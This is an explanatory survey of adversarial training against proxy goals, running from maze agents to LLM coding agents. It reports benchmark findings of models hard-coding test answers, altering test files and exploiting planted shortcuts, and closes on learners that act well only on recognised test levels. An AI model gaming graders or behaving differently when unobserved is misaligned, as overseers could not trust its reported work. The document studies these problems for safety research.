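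Checking only the levels replayed most often would take far fewer judgements. If each level is weighted by one divided by its rank, the top 100 levels in a buffer of 4,096 receive about 58% of the replays chosen by score, so 100 judgements could cover more than half of that training at any one time. Even perfect judgements of those levels wouldn't establish how the agent behaves in others.

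## Generated environments for language-model agents

When the learner is a language model that writes code and runs commands, a level is a task instead of a maze. The task consists of a written instruction, some files to work on and a grader, usually a program that tests the model's output. The reward is typically 1 if the grader accepts the output and 0 otherwise. The true goal is to do the work properly, and the proxy goal is to pass the grader. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong et al., 2026) calls a grader hackable if an agent can reach the target reward without satisfying the instruction. A task with a hackable grader is a distinguishing level, because a model can pass the grader and still fail at the true goal.

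Tasks with hackable graders are common. Zeng and colleagues asked three frontier models to look for shortcuts in 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks, without showing them the graders' code. The models found at least one shortcut in 409 of the tasks (22%). Training on such tasks teaches a model to exploit the grader, as in the maze with the triple cheese, whereas training on the moved-cheese mazes corrected the mouse. Finding these tasks therefore helps only if someone then repairs the grader, drops the task or uses other evidence of what the model did.

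A model can learn the wrong goal even when its grader is perfect. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes "reward-seekers", models that aim to satisfy the grader rather than to behave as the designers intended. When the grader is right, a reward-seeker behaves the same way as an honest model.

### Tasks that separate passing from doing the work

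A passing result does not show how the model achieved it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) notes that the true reward is normally unavailable for an individual attempt. Four recent benchmarks address this by building a second source of evidence into the task.

One approach is to plant exploits in the environment. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) introduce Hack-Verifiable TextArena, which adds a simulated file system to text games such as Wordle and hides shortcuts in it. The software handles every action the model takes, so it can record automatically whether the model used a shortcut. They tested 12 models on 21 games, with five runs of three rounds for each game.

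| Planted shortcut | Games that offer it | Average share of runs that used it | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden solution | 13 | 12.7% | 0% to 56.3% |
| A bug in the game's code | 5 | 34.8% | 8% to 50% |
| The opponent's instructions | 8 | 17.5% | 0% to 60% |
| A way to alter what the opponent reads | 8 | 3.8% | 0% to 31.4% |

How often a model used one shortcut did not reliably predict how often it used another. GPT-5.4 mini never opened a hidden solution but exploited the bugs in 40% of runs. Detection is reliable only for the planted shortcuts, and it counts reading a hidden solution as an exploit even if the model doesn't use it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies a similar principle to tasks in a computer terminal.

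In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) made the shortcuts easy to see. They took 154 hard programming problems from an existing collection and gave the model a folder with the problem, some of its test cases and the script that runs them. The model could change the tests or write a program that hard-codes the expected answers. To catch this, they held back 30% of each problem's tests (up to ten), checked for changes to the test files and had language models judge the finished code. A person then reviewed the flagged cases.

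Using this process, Gabor and colleagues confirmed exploits on the 145 problems with sound tests by OpenAI's Codex (0.7%), Anthropic's Claude Code (2.1%) and Google's Gemini CLI (0.7%). Claude Code also submitted partial solutions on another 20.7%, which they count as undesirable but not as reward hacking. They also ran ten models in a common setup and found no significant trend over time.

The held-out tests misclassified some programs. Three of Claude Code's partial solutions passed every test, and a few honest programs failed a held-out test because they were slow or missed an unusual case. GPT-5, acting as a judge, made only one mistake on the problems with sound tests. However, the sample for comparing judges contained just 12 examples of reward hacking, and contest problems are probably easier to judge than large software projects.

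The tasks in Thaman (2026), *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, are longer and closer to office work, such as cleaning data or tracing a fault through server logs. There are four kinds of task, each with six steps. Thaman added no artificial loopholes, but left grading files where the model could read them, as many public benchmarks do. A grader outside the model's workspace recomputes the answer, and fixed rules search the record of commands and file accesses for exploits. A run can therefore produce the correct answer and still count as an exploit. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed exploits.

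Across 13 models, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training but relied less on reinforcement learning afterwards. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, though the later training of the two models also differed in other ways. Protecting the grading files and checking each step cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in how often the models succeeded.

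In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test worlds from 2017, into text. In the worlds about flawed rewards, the observed reward can differ from a hidden score for the intended outcome, so they need no detector. They tested four models, including GPT-5-mini, which averaged an observed reward of 13.3 on the tomato-watering task but a hidden score of 3.4.

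Some of this gap may come from confusion, because the prompts didn't explain the objective. High hidden scores can also be accidental. In one world, a Qwen model scored well on a safety measure because it misidentified the square that could shut it down as an object to collect.

### What makes exploits more likely

Çağatan and Zhao also trained Qwen models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. In a boat race where the agent should complete laps, the models learned to go back and forth over one square that gave a reward. At the two largest sizes, the observed reward rose to about 22 while the hidden score ended near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps. The untrained models had shown no such gap. Prompts that encouraged exploration didn't solve the problem in the worlds where the researchers tried them, because the models found the shortcut before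 the intended route and settled on it.

All 13 models Thaman tested also took shortcuts more often on harder versions of the tasks, although the available shortcuts were the same. The exploit rates of the two models that had started at 0% rose to 1.8% and 1.2%. Roth and colleagues found the same trend in most of the models and games they tested.

Nine of the EvilGenie problems had tests that were wrong or rejected some valid answers, so an honest program could easily fail. Codex exploited the tests on four of the nine, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. A sealed maze wastes training time but gives no policy any reward. In a task with no honest way to pass, however, an exploit may be the only behaviour that earns a reward, so an adversary that selects impossible tasks could do real harm.

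### Models that write tasks for other models

All four benchmarks are fixed test sets whose designers choose the tasks and shortcuts in advance. This makes it easy to compare models, but the tasks don't change when a model stops using one shortcut and starts using another. A model that recognises a test may also behave better on it than elsewhere. An adversary would look for new tasks in response to the model's behaviour.

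Many recent systems do adapt in this way, though for a different purpose. One model, the proposer, writes tasks, and another, the solver, attempts them. *CompassPlay* (2026) gives a common formula for the proposer's reward:

$$r(x)=\begin{cases}1-s(x) & \text{if } 0<s(x)<1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $s(x)$ is the fraction of the solver's attempts at task $x$ that pass. If the grader is right, a single pass proves that the task is solvable, so the best return is 1 and this score estimates regret. Like the max-latest estimator, it gives zero to any task the solver has never passed, and averages $1-p-(1-p)^k$ over $k$ attempts that each pass with probability $p$. With eight attempts, the average peaks when $p$ is about 0.26.

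Other systems vary the reward but still aim for a suitable level of difficulty:

- In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), the proposer puts bugs into software for the solver to repair. Its expected reward is highest when the solver succeeds about 20% of the time.
- *J-Zero* (2026) rewards tasks on which a judge gives the solver low marks, with extra terms that discourage repetitive or malformed tasks.
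- *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) saves the cost of test runs by using a probe, a small predictor that reads a model's internal activity, to estimate how useful a task will be.

None of these scores distinguishes an honest pass from an exploit. Suppose the solver passes one task honestly on half its attempts. It can't solve a second task, but passes it with an exploit on a quarter of its attempts. With eight attempts at each, the formula gives the proposer an average of 0.50 for the first task and 0.65 for the second. The proposer would learn to write more tasks like the second one, and the solver would learn the exploit. The SWE-RL analysis shows that even without a flawed grader, a sufficiently intelligent proposer can earn high rewards while the solver learns nothing useful.

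The proposer may also supply the grader. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025), the proposer writes a checking function along with each task, so any mistake in that function becomes part of the solver's reward. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) avoids this by having the proposer carry out the task first, which also guarantees that the task is possible. The solver passes if it reaches the same end state, even if it takes a shortcut.

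These systems train solvers to be more capable. Evidence that they reduce proxy-seeking on unseen tasks is hard to find.

### Searching for flaws in the grader

Another kind of adversary attacks the grader directly, before any training. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generates wrong answers and gives each one to a loose grader and a strict one. An answer that only the loose grader accepts is a candidate exploit, and Ray alters these candidates in further rounds to find more. Because the method scores answers by disagreement between graders, it misses any wrong answer that both accept, as does Bukharin and colleagues' method.

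Ray's loose graders contained deliberate bugs and accepted 56% to 87% of the wrong answers, depending on the task type, while the strict graders accepted none. A simple search that kept whatever the loose maths grader rewarded reached an average reward of 0.97, although the strict grader accepted only 15% of the answers. These were small, artificial tests without a language model, so they show that the search works on known bugs but not how many bugs it would find in a real training system.

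Zeng and colleagues automate the repairs as well. They first move the grader to a separate workspace that the agent can't modify. One model then reads the grader's code and looks for an exploit, another patches the flaw, and the search starts again on the patched version. Each patch must pass a review, the patched grader must accept known good solutions, and a fresh model must be able to solve the task without hints.

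Zeng and colleagues used a weaker model for the repairs and stronger ones to test the result. On 102 terminal tasks, Claude Opus 5's attacks succeeded 69.9% of the time before the repairs and 12.1% afterwards. When Claude could read the grader's code, the rate fell only from 99.3% to 63.1%, so the repairs left many flaws in place. The researchers leave the effect on training to future work. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a large language model, describes a similar search that continued until its "hack agent" found no more exploits.

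A list of flaws doesn't show which ones a learner will find. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) concludes from a comparison of studies that whether the model can exploit an error matters more than how often the grader makes it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turn this into a prediction. They define a flaw's exposure as

$$\text{exposure}=N\times\hat p\times\text{FPR}$$

where $N$ is the number of answers in each training step, $\hat p$ is how often the model already produces that kind of bad answer, and FPR is how often the grader accepts it. Suppose $N$ is 256. A bad answer that the model gives 2% of the time and the grader accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. One that the model gives 1% of the time has an exposure of only 2.3, even if the grader accepts it 90% of the time.

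Exploitation took hold in 12 of Lyu and colleagues' 36 main runs. The flaw with the highest exposure was exploited first in all 12, while the one the grader accepted most often was first in only six. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted exploit was often the only success in its group and so had a large effect on training. The researchers had to teach the model the bad answers beforehand because it almost never produced them naturally. Exposure predicts only the first exploit, which another later replaced in several runs.

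### Repairing tasks while the learner trains

A search before training can't cover everything the learner will try. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that the learner's attempts, not code review, first revealed many kinds of flaw. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned during training to overwhelm a language-model judge with complex text, until the researchers added another check.

Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, therefore search for flaws throughout training:

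1. The current grader scores every attempt, and the learner keeps its reward even if the attempt looks suspicious. This gives it no immediate reason to hide an exploit.
2. A detector examines the attempts that passed. It checks what the code did, such as changing protected files. On some tasks, it also runs the passing programs on new inputs and looks for disagreements.
3. Another model proposes a repair.
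4. The repair takes effect only if it leaves the instruction intact, blocks the exploit and still accepts a known good solution.

The last step also guards against false alarms. If the detector flags an honest solution, the repair would have to reject that solution while accepting an equivalent one, which an acceptable repair can't normally do.

Lu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 256 programming tasks, then tested it on 120 unseen tasks that still had their flaws. Four of the defences in the table used the same detector.

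| Defence | Exploits during training | Exploits on unseen tasks | Unseen tasks solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 0% | 24.2% |
| None | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Remove flagged tasks | 44.6% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
| Penalise flagged attempts | 0.14% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Ignore flagged attempts | 0.23% | 0.1% | 40.0% |
| Repair the tasks | 0.06% | 0% | 46.7% |

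This is the most direct evidence that an adaptive method can prevent proxy-seeking on unseen tasks. Training with repair also eliminated exploits on another set of tasks with two kinds of flaw absent from training. Penalising flagged attempts prevented exploits equally well on the 120 unseen tasks, but the model solved more of them when trained with repair. Removing flagged tasks failed because it left only five tasks by step 55.

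The experiment has other limits. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 3,000 examples of exploits, which made hacking more likely. The model didn't exploit the unseen tasks before reinforcement learning, so the comparison shows that repair stopped it from learning to do so, but not that repair can remove behaviour the model has already learned. The 20 training runs covered nearly as many conditions, so small differences between defences could be due to chance.

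### What carries over from regret

| Part of the regret method | In a grid maze | In a language-model task |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's return | Average reward over several episodes | Pass rate, which may include exploits |
| Best possible return | An exact solver computes it | 1 if an honest solution exists, for a pass-or-fail grader |
| Test of solvability | A path search | A reference solution, the proposer's own run or a fresh attempt |
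| Check on the true goal | The reward itself | Hidden tests, activity logs, judges or human review |

Designers can still measure the learner's performance, generate variations and replay the useful ones. But they lack an equivalent of the shortest-path solver, which both proves that a maze is solvable and gives the best return. If a fresh model solves a task without cheating, the task is solvable, but a failure is only weak evidence that the task is unsolvable. For open-ended work such as writing a report, there may be no agreed maximum score.

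Checking for solvability is worthwhile because repairs can make a task impossible. Zeng and colleagues' loop reduced Opus 5's honest success rate from 93.1% to 91.2% with their three checks on each patch, and to 71.2% without them. In one task, the fresh attempt revealed that a patch that accepted all 11 known solutions would have blocked a legitimate new one.

Cost also limits the search for rare disagreements between the proxy signal and the intended outcome. The mouse's simulator runs millions of steps per second on a laptop, whereas Thaman estimates that one attempt by a frontier model costs $5 to $50. At $5 per attempt, finding an exploit that appears once in 100,000 independent attempts would cost $500,000 on average.

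## Can the adversary keep ahead of new proxies?

A learner that has been corrected on one proxy may adopt another. If most of the mazes that taught a mouse to stop heading for the corner had the cheese in a dead end, the mouse may start heading for dead ends. The adversary then has to find a maze with the cheese in an open corridor, after which the mouse may adopt another proxy. Whether this process ends depends on how many levels the adversary must search to find each new disagreement between the proxy and the intended outcome, and on how many corrections the learner needs before no proxy it could learn still fits its training levels.

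If the learner needs $M$ corrections, and a fraction $h_i$ of the levels searched expose its $i$th proxy, the expected total search is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{h_i}$$

If one level in 10,000 exposes each proxy, ten corrections take 100,000 levels on average and 1,023 corrections take about 10.2 million. A maze simulator can run that many levels. The low estimate for one attempt at a level by a frontier language model is $5, so ten corrections would cost $500,000 and 1,023 would cost about $51 million.

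The fraction of levels that expose a proxy probably falls during training, because the proxies that last longest are the ones that few levels expose. If one level in ten exposes the first proxy, and each later proxy is half as likely to be exposed as the one before, correcting ten proxies takes about 10,000 levels and correcting twenty takes over 10 million.

The learner also keeps training during the search. If the adversary scores $s$ levels an hour and the learner picks up $a$ new proxies an hour, the adversary gains ground only while

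$$s\,h>a$$

where $h$ is the fraction of levels that expose the current proxy. The adversary's own choices can raise $a$, as they did when it put the cheese in too many dead ends.

### How much each correction rules out

If there are 1,024 candidate goals, one intended and the rest proxies, the number of corrections needed depends on how the candidates differ.

In one version, a maze can hold ten kinds of object, and each goal specifies which kinds to collect, so there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible goals. A level that contains only keys, where collecting them wastes time, rules out every goal that includes keys, or half of the total. A similar level for each of the other kinds halves the remaining goals again, so ten corrections are enough to leave one.

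In another version, each proxy is "go to the cheese" except in one maze, where the mouse goes to the corner. A correction in that maze rules out only that proxy. A mouse that tries the remaining goals in random order needs about 512 corrections on average and 1,023 at most.

Computer scientists have studied this kind of problem since the 1980s. In Dana Angluin's model of learning from equivalence queries, a learner proposes a rule, and a teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a case where the rule is wrong. A regret adversary acts as the teacher, and its counterexamples are distinguishing levels. Nick Littlestone studied learners that predict one case at a time, and counted their mistakes. *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* (2021) explains that the two settings correspond, because a learner can keep its current rule until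 it makes a mistake and then treat that mistake as the counterexample.

A learner can guarantee fast progress by following the majority vote of the remaining candidates in each level. If the vote is wrong, at least half of the candidates were wrong, and the learner can discard those. With 1,024 candidates, it makes at most ten mistakes.

In the version with exceptions, a learner that votes needs no corrections. In any maze, at most one of the 1,024 goals favours the corner, so the vote always favours the cheese. The number of corrections therefore depends on how the learner chooses among the goals that still fit, as well as on the adversary.

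The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that a worst-case adversary can force on even the best learner. It equals the depth of the deepest complete tree of yes-or-no cases in which every sequence of answers fits some candidate. The dimension is ten for the ten kinds of object. It is only one for the exceptions, because a single confirmed exception identifies the goal. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (2026) notes that this dimension determines the best possible number of rounds against a worst-case teacher, provided the learner may propose rules outside the candidate set, such as a vote.

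Random counterexamples can also be informative. *Bounds in Query Learning* (2019) cites a proof by Angluin and Dohrn that a suitable learner needs at most $\log_2 n$ queries on average for $n$ candidates, which is again ten for 1,024. *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (2023) extends the analysis to infinite sets of candidates. If the correct rule is also drawn at random, the average number of queries is roughly proportional to the Littlestone dimension. Otherwise, even a set of dimension one may have no limit on the average that holds for every possible correct rule.

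A regret adversary picks the level where the learner loses most. That choice is neither random nor as unhelpful as possible, but it may not be the level that rules out the most proxies. If one level has a regret of 0.9 and rules out a single proxy, and another has a regret of 0.3 and rules out half of them, the adversary picks the first. The entropy score that He and Dragan used to choose environments for designers would rank the second higher.

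### How many environments a predictor needs

Research on prediction faces a similar counting problem. A classifier can rely on features whose relationship to the correct answer changes between environments. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a training method for finding features on which the same classifier is best in every training environment.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, calculated how many environments IRM needs in a simple model where the correct label is $+1$ or $-1$. Some features depend on the label in the same way everywhere, while $d$ misleading features depend on it differently in each environment. With a linear predictor and unlimited data from $E$ environments, IRM is sure to ignore the misleading features only if $E>d$.

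The reason is a matter of counting equations. Let $\mu_e$ be the average of the misleading features in environment $e$ when the label is $+1$, and $\sigma_e^2$ their variance. A weighted combination $p$ of these features looks equally trustworthy in every environment if

$$p^{\top}\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\,c\quad\text{for every }e$$

where $c$ is the same everywhere. This gives $E$ equations in $d$ unknown weights. If there are no more equations than unknowns, and the averages are linearly independent, then a solution exists and using it lowers the training error. Each new environment removes only one degree of freedom, so 1,023 misleading features require 1,024 environments.

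An adversary that can choose the environments may do much better. If it builds a second environment that reverses every misleading correlation, the averages are $\mu$ and $-\mu$, which aren't linearly independent. With equal variances, the equations require $p^{\top}\mu = -p^{\top}\mu$, so $p^{\top}\mu$ must be zero. No combination of misleading features can then look useful in both environments, so two are enough in this model. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which introduced the method, reports that two environments were often enough in its experiments and calls its linear bound pessimistic.

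Better learning algorithms can also reduce the number of environments needed. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the spread of the misleading features varies randomly between environments. Its algorithm divides the environments into small groups and uses a new group in each round to discard combinations of features whose spread differs within the group. A misleading combination that matches by chance in one group is unlikely to match in the next, so each round removes a constant fraction of those that remain. The number of environments needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of $d$. On the same kind of data, ordinary training and IRM can still fail with $d$ or fewer environments.

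More detailed labels also reduce the number of environments needed. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) presents an algorithm that needs $\lceil d/k\rceil+1$ environments when the data have $d$ misleading features and $k$ classes. For 1,000 misleading features, using information from ten classes instead of one reduces the number from 1,001 to 101.

A learner may need a minimum amount of practice in each environment, however many environments there are. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives an error bound that can be small only if each environment supplies some minimum number of samples, even when there are infinitely many environments. This is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that a learner with fewer samples would fail.

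All these results concern predictors that learn from given data, not agents that act. They suggest that the number of corrections could be close to the number of possible proxies or close to the logarithm of that number, depending on which environments the adversary can build and how the learner uses them.

### Where neural networks depart from the theory

In the theory, one counterexample permanently eliminates a candidate, but training a neural network on one level only adjusts its weights slightly. The experiments with cheese on a dish suggested that agents may have needed about ten thousand distinguishing levels to stop pursuing a single proxy. At that rate, ten corrections would take 100,000 levels, or about 6% of the 1.56 million in a standard run, while 1,023 corrections would take more than six runs, even if every level were distinguishing.

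A network can also forget. Suppose the adversary makes one correction per round, and the learner loses each earlier correction with probability $f$ per round. After $m$ corrections it loses $fm$ of them per round on average, so progress stops when

$$fm=1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad m=\frac{1}{f}$$

When $f$ is 1%, the learner retains at most about 100 corrections on average, which is more than enough if it needs ten but far too few if it needs 1,023.

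Replaying old levels reduces forgetting, but a level buffer sorted by regret tends to discard the levels that would help. Once the mouse has learned to fetch the cheese in a maze, its regret there falls to zero and a new level replaces the maze. If the mouse later forgets this behavior, the adversary has to find a similar maze again. Designers could avoid this by keeping a separate archive of levels that corrected the mouse in the past and including some in every training batch.

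The learner may also treat a correction as an exception. A mouse trained on a maze with the cheese at bottom right could learn "go to the corner unless the cheese is at bottom right", which fits the evidence as well as "go to the cheese" does. The blind spots in some of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' trained mice are consistent with this. Training doesn't choose the network's next goal by weighing all the goals that fit the evidence, so correcting that goal isn't guaranteed to rule out many others.

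### What favours the adversary

If training reaches a minimax regret policy, the earlier guarantee covers every proxy, no matter how many the learner went through on the way. The counting argument implies a limit on how quickly training might get there, but a simulator can run a great many rounds.

Progress in AI could also help the adversary. A more capable model can suggest more plausible ways for a proxy to fail, which raises $h$, and can find them with fewer attempts. The adversary may not need to be as capable as the learner. When Zeng and colleagues had a weaker model repair flawed graders, the repairs removed most, but not all, of the exploits that had worked for a stronger model. But a more capable learner can represent more proxies and recognise subtler cues, so progress may raise $M$ and $a$ as well. None of the experiments described so far measured which effect is larger.

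Richens and Everitt (2024) give another reason for optimism. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, they prove that an agent can keep its regret low under a large enough set of changes to its environment only if it has learned what causes what in that environment. A learner facing such changes might therefore no longer be able to rely on a correlation between cheese and corners.

Their proof treats the agent as a function that takes a description of a change and returns a policy. The changes are "local interventions", which alter one variable regardless of the values of the others, such as moving an object a fixed distance, and random mixtures of these. Theorem 1 shows that, in almost all environments that meet its conditions, an observer who sees the agent's optimal policy for every such change can reconstruct the full causal model of everything that affects the agent's reward. This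 includes variables the agent never observes directly.

A small example shows how behaviour can reveal a probability. A mouse has to choose left or right before it sees the cheese, and earns 1 if it chooses correctly. In condition A, the cheese is on the left with an unknown probability $q$. In condition B, someone has moved it to the right. The mouse hears only that it faces A with probability $p$ and B otherwise. Its expected gain from choosing left instead of right is

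$$p(2q-1)-(1-p)$$

An observer raises $p$ from zero and finds that the mouse switches from right to left at $p=0.625$. The gain must be zero there, so $2q-1=0.6$ and $q=0.8$. The observer has learned from the mouse's choices alone that the cheese is on the left 80% of the time in condition A. The full proof repeats this kind of test with different interventions to recover the whole model.

Theorem 2 covers imperfect agents. When an agent's regret is small, the errors in the reconstructed model grow in proportion to it, though weak causal links may be undetectable. Richens and Everitt also recovered approximate models from simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a decision between two options and two hidden variables.

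The theorems require the agent to cope with interventions on every relevant variable, which is far more than any current adversary produces. They also cover only decisions that don't affect the environment on the way to the reward, so they apply to classifying an image but not to walking through a maze. Richens and Everitt expect the results to extend to tasks like the maze, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* cites a partial extension by Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025).

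### Why understanding the world doesn't settle the goal

A causal model describes what would happen after each possible action, but not which result the agent should prefer. Richens and Everitt's Theorem 3 shows that an accurate causal model is enough to work out the best policy for any reward function that depends on the variables in the model. For example, a mouse with a perfect model of its maze can compute the shortest route to either the cheese or the corner.

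The proof also assumes that the agent's reward is known. In the left-or-right example, suppose the mouse values cheese on the left twice as much as cheese on the right. The switch at $p=0.625$ then implies $3q-1=0.6$, so $q$ is about 0.53 instead of 0.8. An observer who doesn't know what the mouse wants can't tell whether it strongly believes the cheese is on the left or strongly prefers to find it there.

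An agent's low regret across many changes to its environment is evidence that it isn't pursuing a proxy in those situations, since a mouse that ignored the cheese would have high regret there. This follows directly from the low regret and needs no theorem about causal models. Outside those situations, a good causal model makes the agent more capable of pursuing whatever goal it has, even if that goal is a proxy.

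A causal model could still help indirectly. A mouse that can represent that the cheese produces the reward, and that the corner is only correlated with it, might need fewer corrections to learn the intended goal. But the training levels must still favor that goal.

### Training can go round in circles

The guarantee holds at equilibrium, and training two players against each other may never get there. A toy game shows why. Let $x$ be how far the mouse leans towards the right-hand side of a maze, and $y$ how far the adversary skews the cheese towards the left. The adversary's score is $xy$, which it tries to raise and the mouse tries to lower. The equilibrium is at $x=y=0$. If both players take small steps of size $\eta$ in the direction that helps them most, then

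$$x\leftarrow x-\eta y,\qquad y\leftarrow y+\eta x$$

The squared distance from the equilibrium, $x^2+y^2$, is multiplied by $1+\eta^2$ at every step, so with $\eta=0.1$ the distance doubles about every 139 steps. When the mouse leans right, the adversary moves the cheese left. The mouse then leans left, the adversary moves the cheese right, and the swings get bigger.

Real learners have more options than this, because a mouse that can see the cheese needn't favour either direction. Other update rules, such as Monette and colleagues', can also damp the swings, but training may still settle on a proxy that the mouse could abandon only by changing its behaviour a lot.

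### Early goals can persist

The order of corrections may matter too. Brown and Young trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object, which ended the episode, and lost 0.1 points for every other step. The 12 possible objects combined three colours with four shapes.

They first trained one agent for each of the 12 objects. They then trained a separate copy of each agent on each of eight red or black objects, which produced 96 more agents. Each stage lasted three million steps. The training mazes for these 108 agents contained only the goal object. Another 190 agents had a distracting object in the maze during at least part of their training.

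Brown and Young found three effects among the 108 agents:

- Preferences from the first stage persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds more than an agent trained only on the red cross.
- When the two goals shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger.
- A shared feature also hindered the learning of new ones. An agent that had already learned to seek another red object, and then trained on a red cross, came to value crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

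They explain these effects with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises that sum until it reaches a target. Suppose the target is 1 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red diamond sets red and diamond at 0.5 each. A red cross is then already worth 0.5, so training on it adds only another 0.5, which red and cross share equally.

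| Feature | After the red diamond | After the red cross | After training on the red cross alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Diamond | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Cross | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The agent now pursues the red cross reliably, so its training reward looks fine. But it values the red diamond at 1.25 and the red cross at only 1, so it would choose the diamond if both were present. In the actual model, some features are also easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect another.

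Across all 298 agents, the full model predicted with 88% accuracy which of two objects an agent would choose more often, excluding near-ties. A version that ignored everything before the last stage was 77% accurate, and one that included both stages but ignored their order was 87% accurate. An agent's earlier training therefore affects its later goals, but the order of the stages usually matters less.

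In the second stage, the mazes behind the three effects never contained the old goal object, so nothing penalised the agent for still preferring it. The same model predicts that when another object is present, training will lower the value of that object's features as well as raise the value of the goal's. A maze containing both a red cross and a red diamond, with a reward only for the cross, should therefore weaken an old preference for diamonds more than a maze with only the cross. An adversary that maximises regret will tend to choose the maze with both objects, because an agent that prefers diamonds loses no reward when there is no diamond.

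The study is thus weaker evidence against adversarial training than it first appears. Brown and Young didn't use an adversary, and they trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, with a single type of network. The hindering effect is still a concern, because an agent could earn enough reward from a proxy that shares a feature with the intended goal to slow its learning of how the two differ.

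### When the feedback comes from a fallible evaluator

Persistence slows corrections down, but *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives a result for a case where no correction is possible. An AI system answers questions, and an evaluator rewards each answer that matches the evaluator's best guess. The designers want the system to answer honestly, by reporting what it considers most likely. The system could instead become an "evaluation simulator", which predicts what the evaluator will believe and gives that as its answer.

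One example is a system trained to judge whether code is correct. In training, a human engineer labels simple code without mistakes. In use, the system also sees code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. The rules "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" give the same answers in training but different answers about code with subtle bugs.

The proof for the general case has four steps:

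1. Define two goals. Under $U$, the system earns 1 for the answer that is most likely to be true. Under $\tilde U$, it earns 1 for the answer that matches the evaluator's.
2. If the evaluator's best guess is always correct in training, the two goals have exactly the same optimal answers there.
3. By assumption, there is some situation outside training where the evaluator is wrong. An answer that earns 1 under one goal earns 0 under the other in that situation.
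4. Take a system that is optimal for $\tilde U$ in every situation. By step 2 it is also optimal for $U$ throughout training. A training method that has no preference among systems that perform optimally in training may therefore produce it.

This result shows what may happen, but not how often. A method could still favour honest systems for some reason other than their performance. For example, it might rely on the network's built-in biases or examine the system's internal workings rather than only its answers.

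An adversary that searches for more training situations doesn't provide such a reason by itself. When the evaluator is right, the honest and simulated answers are the same, so the system has no regret and the adversary finds nothing. When the evaluator is wrong, the answers differ, but the feedback rewards the simulated one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also proves, under conditions similar to those of Richens and Everitt, that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. Adding situations with such mistakes therefore makes dishonesty certain instead of possible.

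The adversary needs situations where the designers know the right answer and the usual evaluator would get it wrong. For example, the designers could plant a subtle bug in working code and reward the system for reporting it, without relying on the engineer's judgement. A system that says what the engineer would say would miss the bug and get no reward. But this training would still reward a system for saying what someone who knew about the planted bugs would say, and that system would go wrong on bugs that nobody planted. Each improvement in the feedback changes where the proxy and the intended goal diverge, but they will still diverge somewhere as long as there are questions whose answers nobody can check.

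### Learners that recognise generated levels

A learner can also keep its proxy if it can distinguish generated levels from real use. A mouse that goes to the cheese in generated mazes and to the corner in real ones has zero regret in every maze the adversary can build. If anything visible sets real mazes apart from generated ones, they lie outside the level space, and the minimax regret guarantee doesn't protect the designer there.

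The mouse's rule might be a habit formed in generated mazes that doesn't carry over to anything that looks different, without any intent to deceive. The "reward-seekers" described by Apollo Research and OpenAI would have a more systematic reason to change their behaviour. A model that does the work properly to satisfy a grader loses that reason when it can tell that no grader is present.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor with this structure can exist and look almost perfect in training. Their predictor uses only reliable features on inputs that resemble a training environment, and misleading features on all others. With 1,000 misleading features and a typical setting of the construction, it differs from the ideal predictor on at most about three training inputs in a hundred trillion. In a new environment that is far enough from all the training ones and strongly reverses the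 misleading correlations, it is wrong on at least about 97% of inputs. The proof shows that the standard IRM objective would barely penalize such a predictor, but not that training would produce it. According to Rosenfeld and colleagues, preventing the problem requires training environments that roughly cover the space of possible ones.

An adversary can exploit imperfect recognition. If the mouse mistakes one generated maze in 1,000 for a real one, it will go to the corner in that maze. A test on 256 random mazes has a 77% chance of including no such maze, but an adversary would find one after about 1,000 draws and could replay it. Over time, replay favours mazes that look real.

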